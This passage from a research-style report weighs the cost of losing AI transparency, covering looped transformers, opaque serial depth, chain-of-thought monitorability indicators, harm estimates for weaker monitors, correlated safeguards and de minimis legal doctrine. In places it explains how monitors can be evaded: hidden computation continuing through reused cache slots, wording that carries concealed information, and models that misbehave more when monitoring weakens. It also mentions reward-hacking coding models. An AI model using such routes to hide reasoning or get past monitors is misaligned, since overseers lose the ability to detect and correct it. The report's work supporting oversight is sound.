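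The most careful comparison is *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere. Most evaluations compare models of the same size, so the looped model gets more computation. *SMELT* instead compared looped and ordinary models with almost the same computation per token, number of weights and cache size. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice and had up to 54 billion weights. They needed 6.8 to 18 percent less computing power in training to reach the same quality as the ordinary models. A deployer would pay roughly the same to run either model for the same number of tokens, since the computation per token was about equal.

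Results from smaller studies are also mixed. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 22 tasks. Looping improved reasoning for a given number of weights, and looped models could be competitive for a given amount of computation at run time. But models that gained extra layers during training did as well or better with less training computation. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compared seven designs with up to 500 million weights and found that looping the middle layers worked best when training computation was limited. Looping all the layers could give better results when computing power was not a constraint.

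In *Parcae* (2026), extra loops at run time improved performance by less and less. If this also holds for frontier models, developers have much less reason to loop a model 50 times than two or three times. A looped model could still save a lot of money by writing much shorter chains of thought, but that would remove text that a monitor could have read.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose comparing architectures by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. To calculate it, they break a model into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations in the longest sequence where each needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time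 count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add two pairs and one to add the results.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second hidden layer multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a total of 4.
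- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four numbers (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The network's opaque depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the network runs its second hidden layer three times before producing an output, the opaque depth becomes 2 + (3 × 4) + 3 = 17, with no additional weights. If the original network instead writes its output in readable form and starts again from there, three times in all, it performs 27 steps in sequence. Its opaque depth is still 9, because a monitor can read the output after every ninth step.

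Real models are much deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and at most 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. These are upper limits because finding the shortest possible sequence of operations is generally infeasible. They also published software that does the calculation in seconds, though its results are about 28 percent higher than their hand calculations.

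The result depends on what counts as readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a fairly permissive rule. A token counts as a readable step if the model first learned its meaning from human text, code or other material that people can understand. Tokens don't count if developers add them as new symbols without human meanings, or alter the model so that they carry some other kind of data. The rule deliberately ignores later training, even if it makes the text shorter or garbled, so that a developer can calculate the depth from the design alone, before spending money on training.

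Redwood also counts operations differently and gets 1,954 for the small Gemma model, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure. A legal limit of, say, 5,000 steps would therefore mean little without a rule for counting them. For models with secret designs, Redwood recommends reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

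depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is the number of values in the internal state, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Running all the layers twice would double this to 17,200, and Redwood knows of no open model with a written chain of thought that is deeper than 17,000. Redwood estimates that ordinary growth in model size would raise depth by about 22 percent a year, so running the layers twice adds as much depth as three or four years of growth. A model that fed its internal state back to its first layer 1,000 times without writing any text would be 1,000 times as deep.

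Depth is still only a proxy for how much a model could reason without writing it out. It can overstate that amount. For example, 12,200 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth come from a repetitive calculation that handles only 16 numbers at a time and could hardly contain a dangerous plan. Depth can also miss a real loss of monitorability. If developers train a model to do several reasoning steps at once instead of writing them out, the monitor has less to read but the model's depth stays the same.

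A limit on loops per token may also be misleading, because hidden computation can sometimes continue from one token to the next. A transformer writes each token using results from earlier tokens, which it stores in a key-value cache. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can't use the cache to read results from later layers. But at least one published looped design saves memory by reusing cache slots. With ten loops and five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. The first loop of the next token can then read the sixth loop's result and continue from there. Over 1,000 tokens, a chain of hidden computation could be thousands of loops long, even with a limit of ten loops per token.

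There is no public evidence that a frontier model works this way. The objection also doesn't invalidate opaque serial depth as a measure, since a correct calculation would follow the path through the cache. But it means that a developer should report the depth for an entire response, and that "at most two loops per token" is not enough assurance without details of the cache.

### Five indicators

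Depth does not measure whether a real monitor catches anything. Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose five indicators, one for each condition that chain-of-thought monitoring needs to work. They chose these from 21 candidates, mainly by scoring how informative and practical each was.

| Condition | Indicator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | **Access:** qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the architecture | How much reasoning the model actually does outside the text |
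| People can read it | **Naturalness:** an average legibility grade from 0 to 4 | Clear text that gives a false account |
| It reflects the model's real computation | **Faithfulness:** scores on a set of different tests | Any kind of unfaithfulness that the chosen tests don't target |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | **Detection:** the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor in standard scenarios | False alarms, behaviour outside the scenarios, and activity that the monitor never checks |
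| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching the actions | **Uplift:** the improvement in monitoring when the monitor can read the reasoning | Whether a smaller improvement comes from worse reasoning text or better monitoring of actions |

Faithfulness needs several tests because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in at least three ways, and a model could do well on a test for any one of them and fail the tests for the other two. A model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification, which testers can reveal by planting hints, as in the biasing-features test. A model may also need to write text to reach its answer, even though the text doesn't describe its reasoning. To check for this, testers alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance changes as expected. The wording may also carry information that a normal reader can't see, in which case paraphrasing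 the text should make the model perform worse, even though the apparent meaning is the same.

Uplift is the indicator most likely to mislead when read alone. Suppose a monitor catches 60 percent of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 90 percent when it can also read the reasoning. Better software then raises the first figure to 85 percent. Uplift has fallen from 30 points to 5, but safety has not declined. The chain of thought is now less important, so a larger loss of monitorability might be acceptable. If uplift had instead fallen because the second figure dropped to 65 percent, the monitor would be missing more harmful behaviour and safety would have declined. Davies and Bearman therefore ask developers to report the results for actions alone, reasoning alone and everything together.

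When several indicators get worse at once, the problem began with the earliest condition that failed. For example, if the text has become unreadable, lower detection is expected, and a better monitor may not help much.

### Why the scores are uncertain

Even a single indicator is hard to measure precisely. Guan and colleagues' tests of monitorability are among the most comprehensive, but they can yield very few usable cases. Some add a hint to a question and ask whether a monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. A question only counts if the hint reliably changes the model's answer. For three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the questions that qualified made up, on average, 19 to 24 percent of 90 competition maths problems, 16 or 17 percent of 445 science questions, and 5 percent or less of another 500 maths problems.

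If 18 independent cases remain, a measured detection rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction, which is too wide to enforce a limit of 5 points. Different questions also qualify for different models, so two models can be scored on different sets of questions. The same could happen to one model before and after compression, if compression changes which hints influence it.

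Other tests use problems with only a few known solution methods and check whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. If the model invents a valid method, the test counts its honest reasoning as a failure. These tests also can't measure false alarms, because when the model gets the answer wrong, nobody knows which method it tried.

Tests of misbehaviour are more relevant to safety, but they can label legitimate work as misbehaviour. One coding test requires programs so short that any model that succeeds is assumed to have cheated. For one problem, a reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved it legitimately in 93. The test would count this as cheating and, if the monitor did not flag it, record a missed detection.

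The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. Anwar and colleagues used three models from different companies to grade the same reasoning before and after the repair, and the average grade improved by 0.18 or 0.19 points with each judge. This agreement makes it more likely that the repair helped, but all three judges are language models and could miss the same problems. A developer that wants to enforce a margin should at least test both versions on the same cases with the same monitor, and have people check a sample of the results.

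## How does a loss of transparency add to the risk of harm?

A weaker monitor causes harm only when there is something for it to miss. A developer that has measured a fall in detection can therefore estimate the harm by multiplying four numbers:

added harm = number of tasks × rate of harmful behaviour × fall in detection rate × average damage per missed case

Suppose a payments service uses an AI agent that handles a million tasks a month. In 1 task in 10,000, the agent does something harmful, such as paying a fraudulent invoice, which makes 100 harmful cases a month. The monitor catches 95 percent of them and misses 5 cases. The company then switches to a cheaper version of the agent with less readable reasoning, and the detection rate falls to 90 percent, which doubles the missed cases to 10. If each missed case does $20,000 of damage, the switch saves $60,000 a month in computing but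 adds $100,000 of harm, for a net loss of $40,000.

It would be a good one if the agent misbehaved less often. The break-even rate of harmful behaviour is the saving divided by the other three numbers:

60,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 20,000) = 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000

If the rate stays at 1 in 10,000, the saving would cover the damage from a fall in detection of up to 3 points, which the company could use as a margin. The margin would be 30 points if each miss caused $2,000 in damage, and 0.3 points if each caused $200,000, which is far too small to enforce with existing tests of monitorability.

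"Damage per missed case" here means the damage that detection would have prevented. An alarm that arrives after the money has left the account prevents little of it. The comparison also counts a dollar the company saves as equal to a dollar its customers lose, and the company keeps the saving whoever bears the harm. (Regulators who sort risks into bands of tolerability have to decide how much that matters.)

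### Inputs that change the answer

Few deployers know the rate of harmful behaviour, and it is hard to measure by reviewing a sample of tasks. If the true rate were the break-even 6 in 100,000, a reviewer who checked 10,000 random tasks would find no harmful case 55 percent of the time. At the actual rate of 10 in 100,000, they would still find none 37 percent of the time, so a clean review of that size hardly helps the company decide. The monitor's log is misleading, because after the switch it records 90 caught cases a month instead of 95, which looks like a slight improvement in the agent's behaviour.

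The rate may also change because the monitoring did. Fraudsters who learn that the monitor is weaker may try more often, and a model that behaves well only when it expects to be caught would misbehave more. The company then has to compare total misses before and after:

added misses = tasks × [new harm rate × (1 − new detection rate) − old harm rate × (1 − old detection rate)]

If harmful cases rise from 100 to 150 a month, the weaker monitor misses 15 instead of 10, and the added harm doubles to $200,000.

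A model's behaviour can also improve. After Anwar and colleagues retrained their cheating coding model, it cheated less and the monitor caught more of the remaining cheating. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of cases to 17 percent. Better detection alone would have reduced it only to 54 percent.

Rare disasters make the average damage almost impossible to estimate from experience. Suppose the harmful rate is 5 in 100,000, just below break-even. The switch now causes 2.5 extra misses a month, or $50,000 of harm, and looks worthwhile. But if one miss in 10,000 also leads to a billion-dollar loss, the average damage per miss rises by $100,000, and the added harm becomes $300,000 a month. The extra misses would cause such a loss only about once in 330 years, so the company could run the service for decades without seeing one, and its records would still make the switch look worthwhile.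 Where a single miss could be catastrophic, the estimate of damage has to be based on what the agent has the access and ability to do.

### Safeguards that fail together

Most deployers have more than one safeguard. If the payments service also has a fraud check that stops 80 percent of harmful payments, and its failures are independent of the monitor's, the two together miss 1 case a month before the switch and 2 after it. The added harm is then only $20,000, so the cheaper agent is worth having.

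Layered safety is appealing because several techniques can be much less likely to all fail than one is to fail alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example in which each technique fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, five such techniques would all fail at once 1 time in 10 billion.

They rarely are. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules), all protecting the same model. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. A correlation of 0 means that the failures are unrelated, and 1 means that both defences fail on exactly the same cases. If one safeguard misses a share *a* of cases and the other a share *b*, then

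share both miss = *ab* + correlation × √[*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)]

At a correlation of 0.30, the lowest in that test, the monitor and the fraud check together would miss 3.6 cases before the switch and 5.6 after it. The added harm would be $40,000, twice the estimate for independent safeguards but less than the saving. If the fraud check caught nothing that the monitor missed, the added harm would again be $100,000.

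Safeguards can fail together without sharing any parts, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 percent of easy cases and 19 percent of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Each misses 10 percent overall, so if their misses were independent, 1 percent of cases would get past both. In fact 1.8 percent do, even though neither safeguard influences the other on any particular case. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model explained 71 percent of the association between jailbreak defences. A deployer that tests its safeguards mainly on easy cases will therefore overestimate how often one catches what another misses.

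Using AI models to check other AI models adds another source of overlapping failures. In a classic software experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately for the same job don't fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that a repeat of the experiment, with 48 programs written by coding agents based on 23 models, also found substantial shared failures. It cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. A second AI monitor may therefore add less protection than its own detection rate suggests.

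Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. In one case at Anthropic, the factor was effectively 1. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off the classifiers' blocking on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on models, along with the logging needed to review flagged conversations later. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), it later scanned them with another model, had people audit 62 high-risk conversations, and found no misuse that had given an attacker actionable help.

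A human reviewer who sees the AI's answer first is not an independent safeguard either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so the numbers would probably differ in a real clinic. But a hospital that relies on a second doctor to make up for weaker explanations should have that doctor reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

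### The same calculation for explanations

A doctor who reads an explanation and notices a mistake is doing a monitor's job. If explanations become less useful for this, the calculation is similar:

added harm = number of decisions × rate of wrong answers × rise in the share of wrong answers people accept × average damage per accepted error

The third number is the hardest to estimate because experiments have mostly compared having an explanation with having none. These comparisons give a rough idea of the total benefit that could be lost, but not of how much a given drop in faithfulness would remove.

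Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people questions from a law-school admission test along with AI answers, 40 percent of which were wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5 percent of the time. People who also saw the model's explanation did so 47.5 percent of the time.

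A hypothetical hospital uses a model that makes 10,000 diagnoses a month, 500 of them wrong. If the model's explanations help doctors as much as they helped with the law-school questions, and a cheaper version's explanations don't help at all, switching to the cheaper version would mean doctors correct 100 fewer errors a month. At an invented $2,000 of harm per error, the switch would add $200,000 of harm a month.

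But the same study found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when people saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8 percent) when they also saw an explanation, though their confidence rose. If diagnosis from scans is more like the puzzles, the explanations weren't helping doctors catch errors, so the hospital could make them less faithful without missing more errors. The estimate therefore ranges from nothing to $200,000, depending on the task. The hospital can narrow that range by showing doctors both versions' explanations for cases the model got wrong.

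Explanations may also add to the risk of harm by persuading people to accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested high-school graduates on science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve. The graduates accepted 54.2 percent of wrong AI answers when they saw no explanation, 58.0 percent when they saw an argument for the answer, and 46.9 percent when they saw arguments for and against it. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so all of these differences are uncertain.

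The argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by more, from 60.4 to 74.0 percent. Taken at face value, these rates imply that among 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90 percent of the time, people would accept about 4 more wrong answers and 122 more right ones. The argument would then do net harm only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 32 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which might be true of a cancer diagnosis but not of a film recommendation. A deployer should therefore count the right answers people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

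### Would people notice worse explanations?

A loss of faithfulness would do less damage if readers could recognize bad explanations and discount them, but the evidence is discouraging. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 101 American radiologists and an older model, GPT-4. Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But they followed correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0 percent) as when it was right (90.8 percent). The explanations also didn't clearly help them reject bad advice. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, about 30 percent followed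 the advice with either format. Some of the overall gain may come from better diagnoses, since the model got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't.

Readers notice some kinds of flaw more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a scenario, with reasoning that the researchers had sometimes altered. People reported an error in 69 percent of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66 percent where it contained an invented detail, but only 39 percent where an important step was missing. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations. A confident tone made them less likely to notice problems.

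Missing steps are the flaw most relevant to faithfulness. For example, an explanation may omit the influence of a planted hint or a patient's sex. Park and colleagues' participants could compare the reasoning with the scenario in front of them. A doctor has no equivalent way to check what influenced the model, so she would probably do worse than their 39 percent.

A more accurate model's errors aren't necessarily easier to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models and found that the most accurate tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one small model, training on human preferences seemed to make wrong answers more convincing. When AI raters had accepted a wrong answer without a justification, reading one led them to catch the error 71.7 percent of the time before this training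 and 60.2 percent after it. Nineteen students who judged maths answers were 83.6 percent accurate without justifications and 80.9 percent with them. A cheaper model could therefore make fewer mistakes and still have a larger share of them accepted.

Unfaithful explanations can also cause harm when the model's answer is right. A hospital might use a model's explanations to predict how it would treat similar patients, and so decide which kinds of patients need a second opinion. Mayne and colleagues found that about 15 percent of explanations from two very small models misled every predictor, compared with about 7 percent for frontier models. At those rates, switching from a frontier model to a very small one would give the hospital about 800 more misleading explanations in every 10,000. How many of those would harm a patient depends on how often people act on them.

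Training doctors to use AI isn't enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14.0 points lower than those with error-free advice. Participants could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

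Warnings about particular cases may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians again received advice that was wrong in half the cases. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' judgements, scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. A hospital that accepts less faithful explanations could spend some of the money it saves on ratings like these, although the three rating models may make the same mistakes as the first.

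### What monitoring costs

Monitoring a model usually takes less computing than running it, but the amount is still significant. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the overhead falls on internal research rather than customers, and that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it monitors.

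At that rate, a company that spends $100 on running a model spends another $20 on monitoring it, so abolishing the monitoring would save only a sixth of the total. Switching to a model that costs half as much to run would save $50. The company could then double its spending on monitoring and still pay $90 instead of $120. That seems a better use of the money than keeping the whole saving, provided that the cheaper model's reasoning still contains something for a stronger monitor to find.

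A simpler monitor can cost much less. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they happen, and says it may have a "small impact" on tokens, cost and speed. The developer site Hyrax reports that Anthropic compared this approach with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom faced a dangerous command disguised as a routine request. The testers blocked the command 13.6 percent of the time, and the classifier blocked it 89 percent of the time. People blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests, because harmless requests had used up their attention.

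False alarms therefore limit how much detection a deployer can use. The technology site gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for two versions of the classifier. The first stage alone flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of actions in which an agent had overstepped. The full pipeline cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. (The second figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.)

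On the payments service, the more sensitive version would produce about 85,000 false alarms a month and the less sensitive one about 4,000. The less sensitive version would miss 10 more harmful cases, adding about $208,000 of harm. But if each alarm took five minutes to review and reviewers cost $50 an hour, it would save nearly $340,000 in reviewers' time. That would make it the better choice even before accounting for reviewer fatigue, which would be severe with the more sensitive version because only about one alarm in 900 would be real.

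Real review teams can be very small. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), which summarises Anthropic's August risk report, researchers receive about 50 records of agent activity a week to check by hand after automated filtering. The quieter version of the payments monitor would raise more than 900 alarms a week. If its reviewers read a random 50 of these each week, they would see only 4 or 5 of the 83 real cases it flagged each month. The detection rate in the harm formula has to cover the whole process, including the filter that selects what people see and the people who decide what to do about it.

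OpenAI's rule for its most serious alarms reduces the risk of missing harm but interrupts more work. The company aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of discovering suspicious activity. If staff then can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Each false alarm that staff can't resolve in time therefore stops somebody's work, which gives the company a reason to make its monitor less sensitive.

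## When is a loss too small to count?

The harm formula gives a figure for any loss of transparency, even a fall of a hundredth of a point in the detection rate. A developer that had to justify every change of that size would never finish, so it makes sense to look for a level below which no justification is needed. Lawyers and risk analysts call a risk below that level de minimis, after the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

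The term covers two practices. One is ignoring an outcome because it is very improbable. Someone who drives to the shops doesn't usually consider that she might kill somebody on the way. The other is ignoring a small increase in a risk, as when a dye slightly raises its users' chance of getting cancer.

A loss of transparency usually belongs to the second type. In the payments service described earlier, the agent does undetected harm in about 5 tasks per million. If the monitor's detection rate falls from 95 to 94 percent, that rises to 6 per million. The added risk is one in a million per task, while two American regulators have used one in a million as the upper limit for a negligible lifetime cancer risk. A customer may make thousands of payments in a lifetime.

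### When courts have allowed exemptions

The classic American statement of the doctrine comes from *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a 1979 case about air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had exempted some polluters from a review that the Clean Air Act required. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that agencies usually have an implied power to make exemptions when regulation would "yield a gain of trivial or no value", unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". The agency has to show that the gain is trivial, and the court repeated in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that it isn't enough for the costs to exceed the benefits.

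Companies could easily blur the distinction between a trivial loss and a loss worth accepting. A company that accepts a three-point fall in detection because it saves $60,000 a month is making a cost-benefit argument. The argument may be good, but it doesn't show that the loss is trivial.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered small risks a year later, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Under its policy, OSHA presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion, which did not have a majority, that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk under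 the old limit before lowering it.

In Stevens's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour is. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and where another risk falls between them can depend on the period over which it is measured. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, but 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is half the risk in Stevens's example of a significant one.

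Stevens also put the burden of proof on the agency that wanted a stricter limit, whereas in *Alabama Power* it fell on the agency that wanted an exemption. This choice could decide most disputes about AI transparency, because there is so little evidence. Most losses will be allowed if regulators have to prove that they are significant, but very few will be if developers have to prove that they are trivial.

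The Delaney Clause left even less room for exemptions. Congress added it to the food laws in 1958 and extended it to colour additives in 1960. It bars regulators from treating as safe any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. The FDA argued that any risk below 1 in a million qualified for a de minimis exemption.

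The D.C. Circuit agreed that these risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a mould toxin, every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk. But the judges refused the exemption, "with some reluctance". For other hazards, the law required the FDA to weigh factors such as exposure and cumulative effects. For carcinogens, it didn't allow this weighing once a test came back positive. The judges could see why Congress might have wanted this rule. Cancer frightened people, officials had testified that nobody could identify a safe dose, and legislators saw little value in the dyes.

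The court also admitted that the rule could backfire. A manufacturer that can't use a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a 1-in-10-million risk of some other toxic harm. The court noted too that the exemption hadn't saved the FDA any work, because the agency had needed animal tests and a full risk assessment to learn that the risks were trivial. AI developers would have a similar problem, since it takes far more test cases to show that a loss is under one point than to show that it's under ten.

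The EPA made the same argument for four pesticides and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). It had found that all four caused cancer but refused to withdraw its approval because it considered the risk negligible. According to the congressional auditor GAO, the EPA usually defined negligible as a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million. The Delaney Clause covered the four pesticides because they became more concentrated when manufacturers processed raw crops into foods such as raisins. Pesticides that didn't become more concentrated could escape the clause even if they were more dangerous, but the judges said only Congress could fix this. The Supreme Court let the decision stand in 1993, as the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause.

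Agencies have won other cases. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit said that the FDA could disregard a chemical that migrated from bottles into drinks in negligible amounts. Nobody in that case had suggested that the chemical caused cancer. In *Scott v. FDA* (1984), another appeals court let the FDA approve a dye with a trace of a carcinogen in it, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. In *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), the Ninth Circuit let the EPA exempt minor sources of particle pollution around Phoenix, because the Clean Air Act did not explicitly prohibit such exemptions.

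The courts decided these cases mainly by asking whether the legislature had left the agency any room for judgement, not by the size of the risk. Orange No. 17 was ruled out even though its risk was 19,000 times lower than the FDA's own cut-off. By the same reasoning, a law that flatly required lenders to give true reasons would leave little room for a de minimis exemption, while one that required "appropriate" monitoring might leave plenty.

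### How the FDA set a threshold

The FDA later wrote an exemption, compatible with the Delaney Clause, for chemicals that get into food from packaging and equipment. Under *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995), such a chemical can skip the full approval process if it makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, or about 1.5 micrograms a day.

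The FDA wanted a level that would be safe even if an untested chemical later turned out to cause cancer. On a logarithmic scale, it plotted the potency of 477 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals, which produced a bell curve. At 0.5 parts per billion, most of them would pose a lifetime risk below one in a million. The FDA was less worried about other toxic effects because they usually need higher doses. Of 220 chemicals in two-year feeding studies, none had toxic effects below 100 parts per billion.

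AI developers have no equivalent of the data on those 477 carcinogens. Without a large collection of past losses of transparency and a good estimate of the harm each one caused, a threshold of one point or half a point is arbitrary.

The conditions attached to the exemption are easier to copy. A known carcinogen can't qualify at any dose. Companies can't exempt their own products, partly because experts often disagree about the right assumptions. The FDA also refused to exempt a whole class of chemicals after testing one or two of them, because chemicals in the same class can differ greatly in toxicity. Compression can also affect related models differently. Wang and colleagues found that one technique harmed Qwen2.5-14B but not larger models in the same family.

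The Code of Federal Regulations (2013), under *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles*, adds rules about evidence. If a company reports only how much of a chemical it used, the FDA assumes that all of it ends up in the food. If a test finds none, the FDA assumes that the food contains as much as the test could have missed. It keeps a public list of exemptions and can withdraw one when new evidence appears. (The exemption was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.)

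If the rule about undetected chemicals were applied to AI, a developer whose test can only detect falls of 5 points or more would have to record a loss of 5 points, even if the test found none.

### Why ignore small risks at all?

In standard decision theory, no risk is too small to count. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) describes a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he isn't, and the war would kill several billion people, then keeping the wallet leads to several deaths on average. Under the theory, you should hand it over, which seems absurd.

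One remedy is to drop every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculate as before:

value of an action = sum of (rescaled probability × value) over the outcomes that remain

One reason to ignore trivial risks is that worrying about them leaves less time for serious ones. *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* (Mumpower, 1986) argues that ignoring risks below a threshold is helpful or harmless in most cases. Some philosophers hold that limited time and attention are the only good reason to ignore such risks. That reason would be enough for AI developers to ignore very small losses of faithfulness or monitorability, since they have plenty of more serious problems to check.

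The wallet argument doesn't help them, though, because it concerns an outcome that will almost certainly never happen, whereas the payments service should expect to miss about one more case every month for each point of detection it gives up.

### Splitting risks and adding them up

A probability threshold can give different answers depending on how you describe the risk. In Smith's example, you want to drill into a wall, and 1 in 10,000 houses like yours has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. If you list blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, which is below a threshold of 1 in 15,000, so you ignore both and drill. If you list them together as "asbestos", the probability is 1 in 10,000 and you have to take it into account. Requiring the most detailed description doesn't help, because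 with enough detail every outcome falls below the threshold and you would have to ignore them all.

A developer could unintentionally make a significant loss look negligible by splitting it up. For example, it might report separate drops in detection for forged invoices, altered bank details and duplicate payments, each too small to matter, even though the total drop is large enough to matter.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, think problems like this refute the de minimis principle. If it is applied to one risk at a time, it could let someone ignore so many small risks that together they make a person's death certain. Applying it to all risks at once requires more information than ordinary people have. Two risk researchers, Aven and Seif, defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded in *Can a knowledge threshold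 save the de minimis principle?*

An AI company is in a better position than an ordinary person here because it knows about all its own releases and can add up their losses. This makes the second approach fairly practical within one company, but the company won't know how much its customers are exposed to other companies' systems. According to *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy*, the actual level of ignored risk can differ greatly from the official threshold, so Mumpower recommends judging any such strategy by the whole portfolio of risks. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, likewise argues that aggregation has received too little attention.

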